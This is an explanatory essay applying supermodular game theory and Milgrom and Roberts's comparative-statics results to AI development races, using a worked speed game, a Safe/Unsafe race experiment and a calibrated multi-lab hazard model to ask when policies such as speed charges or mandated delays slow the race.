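# How the fastest and slowest equilibria of an AI development race respond to policy

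## The question: when does a policy slow an AI race?

An AI race is a contest among companies or countries to build more capable AI systems before their rivals do. Economists analyse such contests with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. One branch, the theory of supermodular games, covers situations in which each party has more reason to do something when the others do more of it. The theory's main result on policy describes how the possible outcomes of such a game shift when outside conditions change, so it is directly relevant to whether a government measure would slow the race.

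A government that wants slower development can subsidise safety work, make developers pay for the harm their systems cause, or publicise evidence of danger in the hope that developers take it seriously. Each policy changes incentives, but its effect on the speed of development is undefined until someone specifies which outcomes to compare, because the race may be able to settle at more than one speed under the same policy. Suppose each developer would go slowly if the others did, and would race if the others did. The same companies under the same law could then end up at either pace. A subsidy might slow both outcomes a little, yet development could still speed up if the industry moved from the slow outcome to the fast one for unrelated reasons.

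The question became practical in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) described the wording as careful and slightly vague. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, pointed out that the signers wanted mechanisms for later coordination, not an immediate slowdown. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did ask for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination between governments worldwide. The standing objection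 is that if one company slows down, a rival will press ahead. The signers of the July letter had themselves written that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow alone. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) treats this as one obstacle to pacing, and Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), calls it a prisoner's dilemma.

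By the end of November, Amodei (2026) had outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the limit would start as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to develop the next one, with an exception for safety work. Amodei would also keep tort liability (the ordinary duty to pay for harm done through lack of care) at full strength, but he denies that liability is enough by itself, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic meanwhile delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked whether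 anyone else would do the same. A compulsory wait restricts speed directly, whereas liability lets developers choose their speed, so its effect depends on how they respond to the rule and to one another.

### Players, payoffs and equilibria

The players in this game are the developers, and each player's action is the speed of development it chooses. A developer's payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for it, given everyone's speeds. Its best reply is the speed that gives it the highest payoff, given the others' speeds. A Nash equilibrium is a list of speeds, one for each developer, in which every speed is a best reply to the rest, so no developer can gain by changing only its own speed.

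A game can have more than one equilibrium. The standard example is a bank run. Each depositor is better off leaving their money in the bank if the others do, but better off rushing to withdraw it before the money runs out if the others are rushing too. Calm and panic are therefore both equilibria for the same bank and depositors. In *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Milgrom and Roberts (1990) classify some models of bank runs as supermodular games, along with models of arms races and of the adoption of new technology.

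These examples all involve strategic complements, which means that when one player raises its action, the others want to raise theirs. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer introduced the term in 1985. Actions are strategic substitutes when a rise in one player's action makes the others want to lower theirs. Two firms that sell the same good are usually an example, since extra output from one lowers what the other can earn on an additional unit, which gives it a reason to produce less.

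Comparative statics compares equilibria before and after a change in a parameter that the players take as given, such as a tax rate or a liability rule. If the game has one equilibrium before the change and one after, the effect of the change is the difference between them. If it has three before and three after, there are nine possible differences, and they may differ even in direction.

### The speed game

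A small example makes this exact. Two developers, i and j, each choose a speed between 0 and 1. Developer i's payoff is

u_i = s_i(0.1 + 0.8S(s_j) − t) − s_i²/2 − 1.2s_j, where S(s) = 3s² − 2s³,

and developer j's payoff has the same form with the labels exchanged. The letter s_i stands for developer i's own speed and s_j for its rival's. The bracket is what developer i earns on each unit of its own speed, before costs. It contains a base return of 0.1, which is there even if the rival stands still, and a further return of up to 0.8 that depends on how fast the rival is going. One can think of customers or investors who desert a laggard: the faster the rival, the more an extra unit of speed is worth in keeping them. The function S climbs from 0 to 1 as the rival's speed does, slowly near both ends and steeply in the middle, so a moderately fast rival changes the stakes more per unit of speed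 than one that is nearly idle or nearly flat out.

Policy enters as t, a charge per unit of speed, such as a tax or the part of expected liability that grows in proportion to speed. The term s_i²/2 is the cost of going fast, which rises more than proportionally with speed. The last term, 1.2s_j, is the damage that the rival's speed does to developer i, through lost business or a shared risk of disaster. Developer i cannot change this term, so it does not affect the developer's best reply, but it has a considerable effect on the developer's payoff. The coefficients are illustrative and are not estimated from data.

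To find the best reply, take the rival's speed as fixed and ask when a little more own speed stops paying. An extra unit brings in 0.1 + 0.8S(s_j) − t and, at speed s_i, costs s_i. The developer therefore speeds up until the two are equal:

s_i = 0.1 + 0.8S(s_j) − t,

or stays at zero if the right-hand side is negative. Without a charge the best replies run as follows.

| Rival's speed | 0 | 0.146 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.854 | 1 |
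|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply | 0.100 | 0.146 | 0.273 | 0.500 | 0.727 | 0.854 | 0.900 |

Each developer's best reply rises with its rival's speed over the whole range, so the speeds are strategic complements. The two developers must therefore go equally fast in any equilibrium. If one were faster, the slower one's best reply to that faster rival would have to be the higher of the two speeds, which contradicts its being slower.

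An equilibrium is thus a single speed s that is the best reply to itself. At t = 0 this means s = 0.1 + 0.8(3s² − 2s³). Collecting the terms on one side and dividing by 1.6 gives

(s − 0.5)(s² − s + 0.125) = 0.

One solution is 0.5. The quadratic factor gives the other two, (1 − √0.5)/2 and (1 + √0.5)/2, which are about 0.146 and 0.854. The speed game therefore has exactly three equilibria, with both developers at 0.146, both at 0.5, or both at 0.854.

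The middle equilibrium is unstable. If both developers start at 0.45, the best reply is 0.440, and repeated adjustment takes them down to 0.146. If they start at 0.55, the best reply is 0.560, and they move up to 0.854. The slow and fast equilibria are more stable. A developer that switches from 0.854 to 0.146, or from 0.146 to 0.854, while its rival stays put loses 0.25 of payoff. When it switches to the faster speed, it loses because it spends on speed that earns little in the market while its rival is slow.

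The July signers' complaint that no developer dares to slow down first is true in both the prisoner's dilemma, the game in the Axios headline, and the speed game, so it cannot show which one developers are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is each developer's best reply whatever the other does, so racing is the only equilibrium. In the speed game, racing is the best reply to a rival that races, but slowing down is the best reply to a rival that has slowed and will stay slow. A slow race would therefore last if the developers ever got into one. Someone who expects a developer to speed up when its rival slows believes that speeds are strategic substitutes, and someone who expects it to race regardless has the prisoner's dilemma in mind. Real firms may be in any of these positions, and theory does not settle which in advance. In Fudenberg and Koh's richer model, racing is the only equilibrium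 when the risk of disaster is low, while racing and pacing are both equilibria when it is intermediate.

Suppose a government introduces a charge of t = 0.01, a tenth of the base return to speed. Speed falls from 0.146 to 0.124 in the slow equilibrium and from 0.854 to 0.825 in the fast one, so the charge reduces speed modestly if developers stay in the same type of equilibrium. If they move from the slow equilibrium to the fast one, speed rises from 0.146 to 0.825, even though the charge makes speed less profitable at every point. If they move from fast to slow, speed falls by 0.73. All four comparisons are between an equilibrium before the policy and one after it, and the definition of equilibrium gives no reason to prefer one comparison to another.

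### What the theorem adds, and who proved it

A supermodular game is, roughly, one in which no player's gain from a higher action shrinks when the others raise theirs. The full definition adds conditions on continuity and on players who choose several things at once. The theorem is that if a parameter of such a game changes so that a higher action becomes more rewarding for every player, or at least no less so, neither the largest nor the smallest equilibrium falls. In the largest equilibrium, every player's action is at least as high as in any other equilibrium, and in the smallest it is at least as low. In the speed game, the largest equilibrium is the fastest, at 0.854, and the smallest is the slowest, at 0.146. A charge makes speed less rewarding, so the theorem applies in reverse and neither equilibrium can rise.

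This resolves the problem of definition by comparing the fastest equilibrium before a policy change with the fastest after it, and likewise for the slowest. The analyst can learn which way each moves, or at least rule out the opposite direction, without computing either. The proof requires only that best replies move in one direction as the parameter increases.

The result took about a decade to reach this form. The operations researcher Donald Topkis introduced supermodular games in 1979. He showed that each player's largest and smallest best replies rise with the rivals' actions, and used this to prove that an equilibrium exists. He also proved that the set of equilibria has a largest and a smallest member, and gave a procedure for computing them. In 1985 Xavier Vives brought the idea into economics, where he defined games of strategic complementarities directly by their rising best replies.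 Lippman, Mamer and McCardle studied in 1987 what happens to equilibria when a parameter changes, which the existence results had left open. For games in which every player has a single best reply, they proved that one can pick an equilibrium for each value of the parameter so that the picked equilibrium rises with the parameter. Sobel, in work dating from 1988, allowed for players with several best replies.

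Knowing that some rising selection of equilibria exists is of limited use without knowing which equilibria belong to it. In 1990, Milgrom and Roberts showed that the largest and smallest equilibria are themselves such selections. They credit Sobel with independently reaching a version of this result for games whose actions are ordinary numbers or lists of them. Vives's *Nash equilibrium with strategic complementarities* was also published in 1990, having circulated since 1988. In *Strategic complementarity in games*, Vives and Vravosinos (2024) name two papers by Vives and the one by Milgrom and Roberts as the works that developed the theory for economists.

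The smallest and largest equilibria are useful even if developers don't play equilibria, because they also bound what players do under a weaker assumption. Suppose each player only discards any action that some other action beats whatever the rivals do, then repeats this given that the rivals have done the same, and so on. Milgrom and Roberts proved that every action that survives lies between the player's actions in the smallest and the largest equilibrium. In the speed game at t = 0, this confines both developers to speeds from 0.146 to 0.854. The restriction is weak, since it leaves about 70 per cent of the range, and Milgrom and Roberts warn that in some games the bounds are too wide to be of much help. A charge of 0.01 lowers both bounds by less than 0.03.

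## Checking whether a race game is supermodular

Milgrom and Roberts's theorem covers only supermodular games, so anyone applying it to a model of an AI race first has to check that the model is supermodular. The check uses only the payoffs and does not require finding the equilibria or even the best replies, which makes it useful for models too large to solve by hand.

### The four conditions

The modeller first chooses the actions and an order that determines which count as higher. In a race the obvious action is speed, and faster counts as higher. Milgrom and Roberts then place four conditions on every player n, who chooses an action x_n from a set S_n and receives a payoff f_n that depends on x_n and on the rivals' actions x_−n.

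| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | S_n is a complete lattice | Every collection of the player's actions has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound, and both are available actions |
| A2 | f_n is order upper semi-continuous in x_n, order continuous in x_−n and bounded above | The payoff never drops suddenly at the limit of a sequence of own actions, and it responds smoothly enough to rivals |
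| A3 | f_n(a) + f_n(b) ≤ f_n(a ∧ b) + f_n(a ∨ b), with x_−n fixed | Raising one of the player's own actions never makes raising another less worthwhile |
| A4 | f_n(x′_n, x_−n) − f_n(x_n, x_−n) does not fall as x_−n rises, if x′_n > x_n | The gain from a higher action does not shrink when rivals raise theirs |

In the row for A3, a and b are two plans open to the same player. A plan may list several actions, such as a speed and a level of safety effort. The plan a ∨ b takes the higher of the two values for each action, and a ∧ b takes the lower.

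Together, A1, A2 and A3 ensure that each player has a best reply. The set of speeds from 0 to 1 satisfies A1, but it would not if 1 were excluded, because there would be no highest speed. A1 can also fail when two actions share a limited resource. Suppose a developer divides its computing power between capability research and safety research. It can put all of it into either one, but combining the higher amount for each from those two plans gives a plan that needs twice the computing power it has. Counting less safety research as a higher action restores A1, but A3 then requires that cutting safety research not make capability research less rewarding.

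A3 holds automatically when each player chooses only one variable. A4 requires each player's payoff to have increasing differences in its own action and its rivals' actions, and checking this is most of the work in a race model.

With smooth payoffs, the test comes down to second derivatives. If every action comes from a closed interval and every payoff is twice continuously differentiable, A3 holds when

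∂²f_n/∂x_ni∂x_nj ≥ 0

for every pair of the player's own actions i and j, and A4 holds when

∂²f_n/∂x_ni∂x_mj ≥ 0

for each of its actions i and each action j of each rival m. A cross-derivative of this kind measures how the marginal return to one action changes as another action rises. It has to be non-negative over the whole range of actions and not just near an equilibrium. The second derivative in a single action can have either sign, so the test allows cost curves of any shape.

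In the speed game, the marginal return to developer i's speed is 0.1 + 0.8S(s_j) − t − s_i. Since the derivative of S(s) is 6s(1 − s),

∂²u_i/∂s_i∂s_j = 4.8s_j(1 − s_j).

This is zero when the rival is idle or at full speed and positive at every speed in between, so A4 holds. A1 and A2 hold because the speeds form a closed interval and the payoffs are polynomials. Terms that depend only on the rival's speed, such as the damage term −1.2s_j, drop out. The charge t also drops out, so the game stays supermodular whatever the government charges.

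### An arms race with a single equilibrium

Complementarity allows several equilibria but does not guarantee them. In Milgrom and Roberts's model of an arms race, two countries choose levels of arms x and y, and the first country's payoff is

−C(x) + B(x − y).

The first country's payoff is B(x − y) − C(x), where x is its own arms level, y is its rival's, B is the benefit of a lead and C is the cost of arms. The second country's payoff has the same form with the labels exchanged. B is concave, which means that each extra unit of lead is worth less than the one before. The first country's marginal return to arms is B′(x − y) − C′(x). The derivative of this return with respect to y is −B″(x − y), which is never negative because B is concave. The game therefore passes the test for supermodularity whatever the shape of C. When the rival arms, the country's lead shrinks and an extra unit of lead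 becomes more valuable.

When both countries hold the same level of arms, the lead is zero, so the marginal benefit of arms is B′(0) whatever that level is. If the marginal cost C′ rises strictly with the level of arms, it can equal B′(0) at only one level, so the game has one symmetric equilibrium. The largest and smallest equilibria of a symmetric supermodular game are symmetric, so here they coincide. Any other equilibrium would have to lie between them, so the game has no asymmetric equilibrium.

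The condition on cost is necessary for this argument. If C is a straight line with slope B′(0), every common level of arms is an equilibrium, even though the game is still supermodular. Milgrom and Roberts prove uniqueness for a multi-period version in which arms accumulate and depreciate and the cost of investment is convex. With a discount factor ρ and a depreciation rate δ, each country invests the amount I at which C′(I) = B′(0)/(1 − ρ(1 − δ)).

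In the arms race, when both sides build up together, the cost rises but the return to arms stays the same. In the speed game, the return to speed also rises, from 0.1 to 0.9 as the common speed goes from 0 to 1. Between speeds of about 0.30 and 0.70, it rises faster than the marginal cost, so a developer's best reply changes by more than its rival's speed does, which makes three equilibria possible. If each AI developer cares only about its lead, with diminishing returns and rising marginal costs, the race therefore has one equilibrium and the effect of policy is no longer ambiguous. If a faster industry makes speed more valuable to every developer, perhaps because customers come to expect constant releases, several equilibria become possible.

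Whether the version with many periods is supermodular also depends on how one orders the actions. It is supermodular if one ranks plans by the stock of arms in each period, but not if one ranks them by investment. Stocks in neighbouring years are complements because building costs are convex, so a larger stock this year makes a larger stock next year cheaper to reach. Investments in neighbouring years tend to be substitutes, because arms built this year are still there next year and reduce the value of building more. Anyone modelling AI developers over several years would face the same choice between ranking plans by capability and by research effort.

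### A race with two actions

When developers choose between two actions, we can check A4 by subtracting payoffs instead of taking derivatives. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides a convenient example. Two players choose Safe or Unsafe development in each round. Safe moves a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If both choose Safe, each earns 1 point that round, and if both choose Unsafe, each earns 2. If their choices differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race ends after each round with probability 0.2, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

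Whoever is ahead at the end receives 100 points, and tied players get 50 each. The winner, or each tied player, then risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of a setback is p times the fraction of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, so p is the maximum risk. A player that loses the race faces no setback risk.

The Safe/Unsafe game reduces this to a single choice for each developer between always Safe and always Unsafe. Two Safe developers tie and each expect 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 points. A Safe developer with an Unsafe rival loses the race and keeps only its round payoffs, 9 × 0.6 = 5.4, while the rival wins and expects (1 − p)(100 + 9 × 2.4). Two Unsafe developers tie and each expect (1 − p)(50 + 9 × 2).

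| | Rival Safe | Rival Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Payoff from Unsafe | 121.6(1 − p) | 68(1 − p) |
| Gain from choosing Unsafe | 62.6 − 121.6p | 62.6 − 68p |

With Unsafe as the higher action, A4 requires the gain from Unsafe to be at least as large against an Unsafe rival as against a Safe one. It is larger by 53.6p, so the game is supermodular at every p. This complementarity comes entirely from the setback risk, since at p = 0 the gain is 62.6 against either rival. In a setback, an Unsafe developer loses 121.6 points if its rival is Safe but only 68 if its rival is Unsafe, because it would have had to share the prize with an Unsafe rival, so the same risk deters it less.

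Supermodularity alone again does not determine the number of equilibria. Unsafe is the best reply to a Safe rival when the risk p is below about 0.515, and to an Unsafe rival when p is below about 0.921. The only equilibrium is therefore for both developers to be Unsafe when p is below the first threshold, and for both to be Safe when p is above the second. Between the thresholds, both outcomes are equilibria.

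These results assume that each developer commits to one action for the whole race. Fernández Domingos and Han also consider players who copy their rival's last move. A player who plays Unsafe in the first round and copies from then on finishes half a step ahead of an always-Safe rival and collects the prize at little risk. When such strategies are available, always Safe is not an equilibrium strategy at any of the three risk levels in their experiment (0.1, 0.6 and 0.9). A check for supermodularity therefore has to specify which strategies are available, because a game that passes with two may behave quite differently with four.

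### A calibrated race with a shared hazard

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which a developer's haste can change the probability that everyone loses, which neither the speed game nor the Safe/Unsafe game allows. The model follows N labs through a takeoff period, which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab n chooses a constant share x_n of its computing power for capability research. It uses a fixed share for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

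A larger research share brings forward the date T(x_n) at which the lab completes the takeoff. It also changes the cumulative hazard H(x_n), which measures the danger of a catastrophe along the way. Slower research leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up before each level of capability, although the lab also spends longer at each level. In Gan's baseline the first effect is larger, so faster research is more dangerous. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all of them. If none occurs, every lab keeps a business worth B, and one lab also wins a prize worth Π for commercial leadership. Lab n's chance of winning is

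q_n = e^(−κT(x_n)) / Σ_m e^(−κT(x_m)),

where κ measures how much an early arrival counts. With a discount rate r, the lab's payoff is

U_n = exp(−(1/N)Σ_m H(x_m)) × e^(−rT(x_n)) × (B + Πq_n).

The baseline has three labs and a prize three times the stake (Π = 3B). Gan sets κ at 0.075 a month, so a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. With these inputs, the racing labs put half their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months. If they all chose the same share to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months. The inputs describe a scenario, and Gan does not estimate them from the behaviour of real labs.

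Because the three factors of the payoff multiply one another, the cross-derivative of U_n itself is untidy. Logarithms solve the problem. Milgrom and Roberts's results depend only on which of two payoffs is larger, and taking logs never changes that. They point to a patent race by Reinganum that is not supermodular as it stands but becomes so in logs. For Gan's labs,

ln U_n = −(1/N)Σ_m H(x_m) − rT(x_n) + ln(B + Πq_n).

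Each hazard term now depends on only one lab's speed. The hazard from a rival's speed lowers lab n's payoff by the same proportion whatever lab n does, so it doesn't affect lab n's best reply. Whether the labs' speeds are complements or substitutes therefore depends on the contest for the prize, not on the shared hazard.

To find the effect of the contest, let τ be the number of months that an extra unit of research saves, so that τ = −T′. An increase in x_i raises lab i's own chance of winning at the rate κτ_i q_i(1 − q_i). The contest therefore adds κτ_i g(q_i) to the lab's marginal log payoff, where

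g(q) = Πq(1 − q)/(B + Πq).

A rival j affects this only by lowering q_i, which it does at the rate κτ_j q_i q_j. The cross-derivative is

∂² ln U_i/∂x_i∂x_j = −κ²τ_iτ_j q_i q_j g′(q_i).

It is positive when g′(q_i) is negative, that is, when the lab's incentive to speed up grows as its chance of winning falls. Differentiating g shows that g′(q) has the same sign as B(1 − 2q) − Πq². The labs' speeds are therefore complements when

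Π/B > (1 − 2q)/q².

When a rival speeds up, a lab's expected payoff falls, so it has less to lose in a catastrophe and becomes more willing to take risks for the prize. This tends to make the labs' speeds complements, especially when the prize is large compared with the stake. But if the lab has less than an even chance of winning, an extra month of lead also improves that chance by less than before, which discourages it from speeding up. This second effect doesn't discourage a lab whose chance is one half or more, so the condition holds for that lab whatever the size of the prize.

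When all N labs are level, q = 1/N and the condition becomes Π/B > N(N − 2). Two level labs satisfy it with any prize. Three need a prize of more than 3 times the stake, four need more than 8 times and five need more than 15 times. Gan's three-lab baseline is exactly on the boundary, so a small change by one lab leaves its rivals' speeds unchanged. But when one lab cuts its research share from 50 to 10 per cent, Gan finds that the other two cut theirs to 46 per cent, and when it cuts almost to zero, they cut to 35 per cent. They follow because each now has more than a one-in-three chance of winning, where the condition holds. By the same formula, they would also slow down if one lab pulled ahead, since their chances would then fall below one in three. Their research is therefore fastest when the three labs are level.

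A test at the level point can thus be misleading. With three labs, a prize of 5 times the stake comfortably exceeds the required 3. But solving (1 − 2q)/q² = 5 gives q ≈ 0.29, so complementarity fails for any lab whose chance drops below 29 per cent. With Gan's κ, a lag of less than three months behind two level rivals is enough for this to happen. Complementarity can also fail with two labs. At Gan's own prize, the trailing lab starts to treat speeds as substitutes once it is about nine months behind.

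Whether such lags matter depends on the speeds the model allows. If research shares are limited to between 25 and 50 per cent, no lab can trail by much more than four months, and a prize above 6.4 times the stake is enough to make a three-lab race supermodular. Over the full range from the jointly best share of 0.06 per cent to the maximum of 95 per cent, the prize would have to be about 14,000 times the stake. The cross-derivative test is somewhat stricter than necessary, because failures at speeds a lab would never choose in reply don't matter. But if the cross-derivative is negative at a well-behaved best reply, the lab slows down as its rival accelerates, and rescaling payoffs cannot change this.

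### When speeds are not complements

If every developer slows down when its rivals speed up, the race has no fastest or slowest equilibrium unless it has only one equilibrium. Roy and Sabarwal (2007), in *On the (Non-)Lattice Structure of the Equilibrium Set*, prove that under this condition, called strict substitutes, no equilibrium has every developer going at least as fast as in a different equilibrium. For two developers the argument is short. Suppose both went at least as fast in one equilibrium as in another, and the first went strictly faster. The second would then face a faster rival, so its best reply would be strictly slower, which contradicts the assumption that it went at least as fast. Several equilibria can still exist, but moving from one to another would speed up some developers and slow down others, so there would be no fastest equilibrium to compare before and after a policy.

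Some predictions about policy still hold. Roy and Sabarwal also show that when a parameter raises the best replies, no new equilibrium lies below an old one. A charge on speed lowers the best replies, so no equilibrium after the charge can have every developer going at least as fast as in an earlier equilibrium and at least one of them faster. This rules out the jump from slow to fast that was a problem in the speed game, but one developer could still speed up while another slows down. Identical developers can have at most one equilibrium with equal speeds, and a charge cannot raise that common speed.

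Monaco and Sabarwal (2012), in *Monotone Comparative Statics in Games with both Strategic Complements and Strategic Substitutes*, report that if even one player has strict substitutes and always has exactly one best reply, no two equilibria can be ordered, however the other players interact. In one of their examples, an established firm always produces less when an entrant produces more, while the entrant's best output first rises and then falls as the established firm produces more. A rise in demand makes both want to produce more at any given output of the other. Yet between one of the three equilibria and the nearest one after the rise, the established firm's output falls from 2 to 1.69, because the entrant's rises from 4 to 8.63. An AI race could have the same problem if one trailing lab slowed down when the leaders sped up, while the leaders matched one another. Gan's labs are harder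 to analyze because every one of them can treat speeds as complements at some speeds and as substitutes at others, so neither set of theorems covers the whole game.

When two developers' speeds are strict substitutes, the game can still be made supermodular by reversing the order of the second developer's actions, so that slower counts as higher. Vives applied this method to firms that compete in output. The two developers' actions become complements, and the largest equilibrium is the one in which the first developer is fastest and the second slowest. The theorem then implies that a charge on the first developer alone weakly slows it and weakly speeds up its rival in both extremal equilibria. The theorem does not determine the direction of the effect of a charge on both, because such a charge pushes the first developer's action down and the second's up in the new order. The method also fails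 for three developers who all regard speeds as substitutes, since at least two of them must share the same order and their actions remain substitutes.

Escobar (2024, *Comparative statics in strategic form games*) offers a partial remedy that works for any number of players. He replaces a best reply that sometimes falls with its monotone envelopes. The upper envelope is the smallest non-decreasing function above the best reply, and the lower envelope is the largest one below it. A policy then has a predictable effect if it moves the best replies far enough to pass the envelope. A charge does this if each developer's marginal return after the charge, against any rivals, is lower than its marginal return before the charge against the same rivals or any faster ones. This condition requires the charge to lower a developer's marginal return by more than faster rivals could.

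In Gan's baseline, the charge would not have to be large if the labs stayed fairly close together. The contest term g(q) peaks at 0.333 when a lab's chance is one in three. It is still 0.300 when the chance is one in five, which puts the lab about nine months behind two rivals that are level with each other. A charge that removed more than a tenth of the contest's peak incentive would therefore meet the condition, as long as no lab could fall more than those nine months behind. Escobar's theorem also requires each lab's payoff to have a single peak or a flat top in its own speed, which Gan's model does not guarantee. The theorem's conclusion is also weaker, since for every old equilibrium there is a new one in which no lab is faster, but a fastest and a slowest equilibrium need not exist.

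### How developers react to one another

The evidence on whether actual developers' speeds are complements is indirect. Fernández Domingos and Han's participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so, as complementarity would suggest. They were also more likely to choose it when they had fallen behind, which counts against the discouragement in Gan's model. But these are exploratory correlations among 338 people recruited online and playing for a few pounds.

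Company policies could reveal more. A developer might write into its safety framework that it will hold back only while its rivals do, which would fit a game of complements. This would still be weak evidence, because a promise to keep up if others press ahead does not show that the company would slow further if they slowed, and a company has an interest in blaming its pace on its competitors. The AI safety accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 does not help either. As Gan points out, it commits them to controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so a company could comply in full without reacting to anyone else's pace.

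Anthropic's decision to delay the pretraining of its next model is closer to a real test, because a rival can either follow or use the extra time to get ahead. Even if rivals also slowed down, they might be responding to the same new evidence of danger, or expecting the same law, rather than reacting to Anthropic. A delay caused by something that affects only one company, such as a failed training run or a court order, would separate these explanations better. It would also have to be long enough to matter, since in Gan's baseline the other labs don't react when one of three level labs slows down slightly.

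## Finding the fastest and slowest equilibria and proving which way they move

If a race model is supermodular, an analyst can find its fastest and slowest equilibria by applying the best replies repeatedly, starting once from the highest possible speeds and once from the lowest. The same procedure shows why these two equilibria limit what players do even out of equilibrium. It also gives a short proof of which way the two equilibria move when policy changes, provided the policy enters the payoffs in a way that meets one further condition.

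### Working inwards from both ends

In the speed game without a charge, if both developers start at the highest speed, 1, the best reply for each is to slow to 0.9. The best reply to 0.9 is 0.878, and the following rounds give 0.867, 0.861, 0.858 and eventually 0.854. If both start at 0 instead, they speed up to 0.1, 0.122, 0.133, 0.139 and eventually 0.146. These limits match the fastest and slowest equilibria found by solving the cubic equation.

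The sequence that starts from the top speed, 1, never rises. The first step cannot increase either developer's speed, because 1 is the maximum. Best replies rise with the rival's speed, so in every later round, a developer whose rival is no faster than in the round before will be no faster either. Since speeds also cannot fall below zero, the sequence converges to a limit.

That limit is an equilibrium, because neither developer can gain by changing speed. In every round, each developer plays a best reply to its rival's speed in the round before, so no other speed could have given it a higher payoff. Payoffs are continuous, so if a change of speed raised a developer's payoff at the limit, it would also have raised it in rounds close enough to the limit, which is impossible.

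The equilibrium at 0.854 is also the fastest one. In any equilibrium, each developer's rival goes at 1 or slower, so the developer's own best reply is at most 0.9. Each developer therefore faces a rival at 0.9 or slower and goes at 0.878 or slower itself. Repeating this step shows that no equilibrium speed exceeds any term of the sequence, so none exceeds 0.854. The same reasoning in reverse shows that the sequence from 0 rises to the slowest equilibrium. If a developer has several best replies to the same rival speed, the procedure uses the highest on the way down and the lowest on the way up.

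In the speed game, eight rounds from the top come within 0.001 of the fastest equilibrium. Larger models can take much longer. In *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria*, Etessami, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) studied a grid in which each of d variables can take N values. Every round before the last changes at least one variable by at least one step, so the procedure ends after at most d(N − 1) rounds, but it may need all of them. When the variables are continuous, no general limit applies to the number of rounds needed to come within a given distance of the extremal equilibrium.

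Finding any one equilibrium can be much quicker. With two variables and 1,000 values for each, a divide-and-conquer search needs about 100 best-reply evaluations, compared with a worst case of 1,998 rounds. But that search may find an equilibrium between the slowest and fastest. Etessami and colleagues prove that finding the largest or smallest equilibrium is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every game. A theorem that shows which way the equilibria move, without anyone having to compute them, is therefore especially useful in models with many developers and many decisions.

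### Speeds that a developer would never choose

The two sequences also describe what happens when developers rule out strongly dominated actions. An action is strongly dominated if some other action does better whatever the rivals do. A developer's return per unit of speed, before costs, is at most 0.9, which it reaches when its rival goes at speed 1. Above 0.9, the last bit of speed costs more than it earns, so 0.9 does better than any faster speed whatever the rival does. The return is never below 0.1, so 0.1 does better than any slower speed. Removing the strongly dominated speeds leaves the range from 0.1 to 0.9.

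If each developer knows that the other will stay in this range, it can repeat the reasoning. Its rival's speed is at most 0.9, so its own return is at most 0.878, and speeds above 0.878 are now dominated too. The next round removes speeds above 0.867. Over the same two rounds, the lower limit rises from 0.1 to 0.122 and then to 0.133. Each round of elimination moves the limits to the next terms of the two best-reply sequences.

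Milgrom and Roberts prove that this works in every supermodular game. Suppose that player n's rivals choose actions no higher than those in some list z. Let b be the player's largest best reply to z, and let a be an action that is not at or below b. As before, a ∧ b takes the lower value of each component and a ∨ b the higher. Then, for every list x of rivals' actions no higher than z,

f_n(a, x_−n) − f_n(a ∧ b, x_−n)
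≤ f_n(a, z_−n) − f_n(a ∧ b, z_−n)
≤ f_n(a ∨ b, z_−n) − f_n(b, z_−n) < 0.

The first inequality follows from A4, because the gain from a higher action is largest when the rivals' actions are highest. The second inequality is A3 rearranged. The final expression is negative because a ∨ b lies above b, and b is the largest action that is optimal against z. The player therefore does better with a ∧ b than with a, whatever its rivals do within the limit, and can discard a. When each player chooses only a speed, a is a speed above b, and the second inequality becomes an equality.

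Theorem 5 of Milgrom and Roberts follows: each player has a largest and a smallest action that survive every round of elimination, and the largest ones together form a Nash equilibrium, as do the smallest ones. The proof starts from the top and bottom of the action sets and applies the argument above in each round. After k rounds, every surviving action lies between the k-th terms of the two best-reply sequences. A1 ensures that these sequences have limits among the available actions, and A2 ensures that the limits are equilibria. Elimination never removes an equilibrium action, because an equilibrium action is a best reply to rivals' actions that also survive. The limits are therefore each player's largest and smallest surviving actions.

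This result covers rationalizable actions as well as Nash equilibria. An action is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about the player's rivals that gives weight only to actions the rivals could justify in the same way. In the speed game, 0.6 is rationalizable although it belongs to no equilibrium. It is the best reply to a rival at 0.584, which is the best reply to 0.571, and so on towards 0.5. Every speed from 0.146 to 0.854 is rationalizable, because each is the best reply to some speed in the same range.

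In a mixed equilibrium, players may choose at random among several best replies. With a maximum risk of 0.6, the Safe/Unsafe game has an equilibrium in which each developer chooses Unsafe with a probability of about 0.32, which makes its rival indifferent between the two actions. The speed game has no such equilibrium because its cost term gives each developer only one best reply to any belief about its rival.

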